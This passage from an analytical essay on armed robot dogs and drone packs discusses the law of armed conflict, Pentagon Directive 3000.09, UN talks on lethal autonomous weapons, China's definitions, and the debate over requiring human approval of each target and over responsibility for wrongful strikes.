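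Manufacturers also distort reports of combat. When a brigade used a Droid to attack a building near Kostyantynivka, DevDroid announced about 20 Russian dead, a figure that 24 Канал said the video alone could not confirm. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault*, based on the company's account, says the robot "detected and destroyed" two drones, although a soldier was operating it. Such wording makes a remotely controlled gun sound autonomous, which helps to sell it. A brigade that used the heavier Droid in December 2025 was more precise, telling UNITED24 Media that one of its operators had spotted a Russian troop carrier on a thermal camera.

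The reports give the least evidence about how operators decide whether to fire. Armies publish videos of successful strikes, so there is no public footage of an operator looking at a picture and refusing to fire. Counting how many targets operators turned down, and how many strikes they called off after losing the link, would require the units' own mission records.

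## What the law and military rules require

The law of armed conflict applies to a strike by a robot dog just as it does to a shot by a soldier. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) lists the law's main requirements: forces must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. The fullest statement of these rules is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. China, Russia and Ukraine have joined it. The United States has not, but its military manual accepts similar duties.

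The protocol has no rule about humans in or on the loop, so an army has to work out how the protocol's general rules apply to a pack.

### A civilian comes out of the next house

Suppose the operator has approved a strike on a man holding a rifle in a doorway. The armed robot needs four more seconds to get a clear view. In that time, a woman comes out of the next house and stops two metres from him.

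*Distinction* means that forces may attack fighters and military objects but not civilians, and must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. The man remains a lawful target unless he surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight. The woman is not a target, and the approval doesn't cover her. The law also forbids attacks with weapons that can't be aimed at a specific target. If the software often confused two people standing close together, the army could not lawfully use the pack in a crowded street, however carefully the operator checked each picture.

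*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker expects. The rule sets no fixed ratio between the two. A commander could accept more risk to the woman if the man was about to fire on a platoon than if he was guarding an empty house.

The choice of weapon matters too. The Chinese strike wolf can carry a rifle or a grenade launcher, and a grenade is much more likely than a bullet to hit someone two metres from the target. If the operator approves only the target and software selects which robot fires, the software's selection may determine whether the strike is lawful.

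The rule of *precautions* requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

This last duty is a problem for a system that relies on confirmation alone. Somebody or something has to detect the woman during those four seconds. An operator who has moved on to the next nomination won't see her, and an operator without a veto couldn't stop the shot anyway. An army might argue that nothing "became apparent" because nobody was watching. That is a weak defence if the army could easily have kept someone watching, since it also had to take feasible precautions when it planned the attack.

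The protocol requires the attack to stop but does not require a person to stop it, so software could help. A robot that held its fire whenever someone new came into view would often stop unnecessarily, but this would usually delay the strike by only a few seconds, whereas firing unnecessarily could kill someone. It is therefore reasonable to let software stop a strike by itself even if only a person may start one.

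If the operator has only a veto, the robot can fire because she didn't respond in time, and she may never have verified the target. The commander would then have to argue that the checks made before the mission were enough. That argument could succeed for a limited area of empty ground where only enemy vehicles move, but it is much harder to make for a street where people live.

### What the Pentagon's directive demands

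The American military adds its own rules in Directive 3000.09. The central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting.

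The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. It also requires an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is especially relevant to swarms. The weapon's display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. After software changes, testers must check that important safety features still work.

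Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review. Applied to robot packs, the exemptions work roughly like this:

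| Pack | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Has no mode for choosing and attacking targets by itself | No |
| Normally waits for approval, but has a mode for attacking by itself | Yes |
| Attacks people unless a supervisor stops it | Yes |
| Shoots only at incoming drones to defend its own robots, under supervision | No |

The second row closes part of a gap in the definitions, because a pack with a setting that lets it fire without approval needs the review even if soldiers normally leave the setting off. Commanders in the field also need approval to modify a weapon so that it no longer meets the conditions of its exemption. But the exemption in the first row depends on how the weapon is *intended* to function, so a pack whose software could attack by itself might still qualify if its designers never meant it to do so.

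The exemptions in the last row do not cover soldiers on foot. One covers bases and vehicles with people in them, and the other covers deployed robots. On a literal reading, a robot dog that shoots down drones by itself needs senior review if it is protecting a squad on foot, but not if it is protecting the robots beside that squad.

A weapon exempt from the senior review still has to meet the testing and human-judgment rules. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a copy of a statutory provision in a database of AI legislation, requires the secretary to give notice of such waivers. Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes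 the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the process to specific weapons.

### Why the directive doesn't require approval of every shot

A weapon in the lowest category can attack a specific group after an operator selects that group once, and a weapon in the highest category can attack targets that no operator selected, if it passes the review. "Appropriate" judgment could therefore mean either looking at each man in a street or deciding in the morning which street the pack may search.

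Just Security gives an example of how the group rule can fail. A brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, since nobody can be sure that any given tank in the area belonged to the original formation.

The same could happen in a town. If an operator approves an attack on four men beside a van and they then walk into a market, a cautious army would treat the approval as expired. The directive's testing rules tend to support this, because they require the weapon to stop or ask for input when it can't complete an attack as intended, but they leave the army to decide what it intended.

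Pentagon officials sometimes promise more than the directive requires. An official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The statement describes current practice, which the department could change without breaking the directive. It also doesn't specify whether each shot counts as a critical operational decision.

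### The revision that was due in September

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reported that the update called for in President Trump's June 2026 memorandum had not come out by late September. News coverage up to the start of December gave no sign of it either, so the January 2023 version was apparently still in force.

Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the update would weaken it. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how the department would prevent attacks on friendly troops and host-country civilians. He also warned that opponents could provoke such incidents to turn allied governments against American bases.

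Congress may write some of the rules into law. Xiaodon Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. Under the draft, systems would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or stop, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also create a repository of information on failures and near misses. It would not require a person to approve each target, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft's chances in the full Congress were uncertain, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

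The military's targeting doctrine has moved in the other direction. A revision approved in April describes a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, which would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. That description doesn't authorise any particular weapon, but it suggests that planners think the need for human confirmation may be temporary.

### The UN text

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

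The CCW GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts, spent three years drafting the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Its draft of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling Text*, would have prohibited using such weapons to attack civilians and called on states not to acquire any that can't comply with the law of armed conflict. It would also have required "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

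Early in 2026 the chair moved that phrase from the part about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. If existing law already requires human control, every army has to exercise it now, whereas a new duty might bind only the states that accept a new agreement.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, the chair later told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). According to a Washington Post account relayed by IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text. They removed language requiring the weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, as well as a provision for people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

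That provision came closer than anything else in the talks to requiring a person to confirm targets identified by AI. Under such a rule, someone would have had to review the targets a pack nominated. The revised text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law, but a commander could claim to exercise both by choosing the area and hours of operation.

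Turkey gave a similar reading. According to a United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate said that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and don't mean constant, direct control at every phase. States therefore agree more on the wording than on what it means.

谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relaying the same Post report for China's state news agency, adds that the deleted items resembled provisions of the Pentagon's own directive. Those provisions would still bind American forces, at least until the revision. Because of the deletions, other armies would not have to meet them, and the United States would have no international obligation to keep them if it changed its policy.

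### Two more years of talks

The members met again in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for a review conference, held every five years. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and others had asked them to open negotiations on a binding treaty under a one-year mandate.

They got a weaker result early on 21 November. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that states agreed to develop an instrument over two years, and that the expert group will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted a missed opportunity.

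According to the Greek site InfoCom (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026), citing the Guardian, counted Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine's position is notable because it has more reason than most countries to want weapons that keep working under jamming.

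The UN General Assembly doesn't need consensus to pass a resolution, and the majority there is larger. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a resolution on these weapons in December 2024, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. In October 2026, the Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument, and the ICRC said in November that 163 states supported that call. These resolutions aren't binding, but they show that supporters could probably write a treaty outside the convention. Campaigners got a ban on anti-personnel landmines that way in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

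### China's narrow ban and the robot wolves

China has said that it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and it defined them in a working paper for the Geneva talks in 2022. The paper gives five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
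- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five traits to be unacceptable, as the wording suggests, almost nothing an army would want to buy would count. Few commanders want a weapon that they can't stop and that attacks regardless of target, since it could hit their own soldiers.

Chinese media report that the robot wolves wait for permission to fire. If so, they are lethal but fail the second test. They would probably fall outside the ban even if an army set them to shoot, without permission, anyone their software classed as armed. An operator could still order them back, and they would still be choosing among targets, even if they chose badly. China could sell wolves set up this way while calling for a ban on unacceptable weapons.

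The paper's test for acceptable weapons is harder to pass. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A robot wolf that waits for permission and obeys a stop order passes this test while its radio works. Drones that carry on an attack with "zero signal", as CETC's engineers put it, apparently don't, because nobody can suspend a drone that can't receive a message. These drones also don't have all five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, so they fit neither category, and neither would many of the disputed swarms.

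### Must a person approve each target?

Campaigners often call for *meaningful human control*, a phrase that is popular partly because people who want quite different rules can support it. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that humans can't meaningfully control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. For a robot pack, meaningful control should at least mean that the person in charge knows what the robots are likely to attack, has time to judge, and can stop them. People disagree about whether that person must also approve each target.

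People who think the operator must approve every target argue that the legal judgments concern a particular person at a particular moment. A commander at noon can't know whether a man in a doorway at five will have his hands up in surrender. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that weaker rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without effective human control. The campaign groups' joint statement doesn't explicitly demand approval of every target, but the review provision deleted in Geneva came close to requiring it.

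The best objection to requiring human approval is that the approval can be meaningless. An operator who approves every target the software nominates protects nobody and gives the army an excuse for the deaths, and a rule that counts approvals may encourage this. That is a good argument for also requiring enough time, good images and enough reviewers, but a poor one for removing the reviewer, since nobody would expect the software to make fewer mistakes without her.

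The International Committee of the Red Cross would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict, and those that target human beings. It would restrict the rest by type of target, place, duration and scale, keep them away from civilians, and require that a person supervise them and be able to intervene. Within those limits, a weapon could attack a tank or a missile without anyone approving that particular strike.

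The ICRC's distinction between people and objects has a practical basis. A tank is a military object whatever it is doing, while a person's status can change in a second, when he drops a rifle or falls wounded. A military critic can object that the distinction protects a soldier on foot but not the four soldiers in a tank. For the packs discussed here, which mostly carry guns for use against people, the ICRC's position has nearly the same result as the first view. The ICRC would ban a pack that picks its own human targets, but a pack whose operator picks each target isn't an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense. The two positions differ mainly over swarms that hunt vehicles.

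The third view is that speed and jamming will make individual approval unworkable. The revised American doctrine says the pace of future war and opponents' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Supporters of this view can also argue that an army unable to use its robots under jamming may fall back on artillery, which could kill more civilians.

The same doctrine concedes that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". The argument also covers fewer cases than its supporters need. Speed is decisive against incoming rockets, but both the directive and the ICRC's approach already allow for that case. Jamming is a serious problem for strikes on vehicles, but an operator can often approve those before the link fails. That leaves mainly new attacks on people whom nobody has looked at, in places where the robots have lost contact.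 The law's word "feasible" gives an army some leeway in an emergency, but losing contact is not an unforeseen emergency for an army that bought the weapon knowing this would happen often.

### Who is responsible for the wrong strikes?

The UN maintains that legal responsibility stays with states and people because nobody can transfer it to a machine, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). But that principle doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the people involved.

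The careful reviewer's approvals in the invented town led to 23 strikes, five of them on bystanders. Each time, she looked at the picture and believed she saw a fighter.

*The operator* probably committed no crime. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires that the attacker intended to attack them or knew she was doing so, which excludes an honest mistake. If she had approved every picture within a second, a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless, but courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough.

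*The commander* can be liable for unlawful orders, and also for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that he knew or should have known about. Liability for subordinates' crimes is little use here, because the operator committed no crime and a robot isn't legally a subordinate. Liability for orders is more promising, because the commander may know how often the strikes go wrong. The operator can't tell which of her 23 approvals are wrong, but if he has seen trial results in which a fifth of the strikes hit bystanders, he knows before the pack leaves the base to expect four or five wrong ones. He also decides how many reviewers there are and how much time they get. If he sends the pack anyway, the predictable share of wrong strikes is mainly his responsibility, or that of the officers who wrote his procedures.

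Responsibility is harder to assign when a commander approves a group as the target and the software interprets what the group includes. In the example of the scattered tanks, according to Just Security, it is unclear whether or how command responsibility would apply to the commander who approved the original target.

*The state* is responsible for violations by its armed forces, even if no guilty individual has been identified. This makes it the most dependable party to hold responsible when many people contributed to an error. But a reasonable mistake may not be a violation, and victims' families usually can't force a foreign government into court.

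*The maker* might have overstated the software's accuracy or left a known fault in place. Families could try to sue, but American law, for example, often protects contractors who built what the government specified and warned it of the dangers they knew about. An army is better placed than civilians to hold the maker to account, because it has a contract with the maker.

All four can blame one another unless somebody keeps good records. Suppose the log shows that the operator got 40 target nominations in ten minutes, or one every 15 seconds on average. An investigator could then ask who set that pace, what picture she had for each strike, whether the bystander was in it, and what confidence level the software reported. The Senate committee's draft would require the Pentagon to keep much of this information. The Geneva text had included references to traceability, which would have encouraged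 other armies to keep similar records, but according to Human Rights Watch, those references were among the items removed before the experts adopted the text.
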